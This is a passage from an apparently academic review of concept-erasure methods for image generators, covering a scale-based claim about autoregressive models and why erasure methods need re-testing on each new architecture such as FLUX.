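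Yang and colleagues propose as an axiom that the coarsest scale fixes every concept in the prompt. This is an empirical claim, and their own formula for the generator gives a reason to test it further, since the prompt influences the prediction at every scale:

$$p(r)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}p(r_i\mid r_{<i},c)$$

Here $r_i$ is the detail added at scale $i$ and $c$ is the prompt. The coarsest scale may well determine whether a picture contains a person, but it is less obvious that it determines an artist's brushwork, which appears mostly in fine detail. Style erasure would therefore be a good test of the claim.

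Yang and colleagues also reproduced EAR and another autoregressive method, and found that both erased concepts incompletely and took a lot of compute to train. Yang's team was promoting a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

For any new generator, an evaluator needs to measure the base model's rates again, repeat the paraphrase and neighbour tests, and design attacks for the new architecture. This applies to FLUX as well as to autoregressive models. When Wang and colleagues applied ESD to FLUX, it preserved less than half of the neighbour images. Without these checks, a high H-score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 justifies trying a method on a newer model but not relying on it there.
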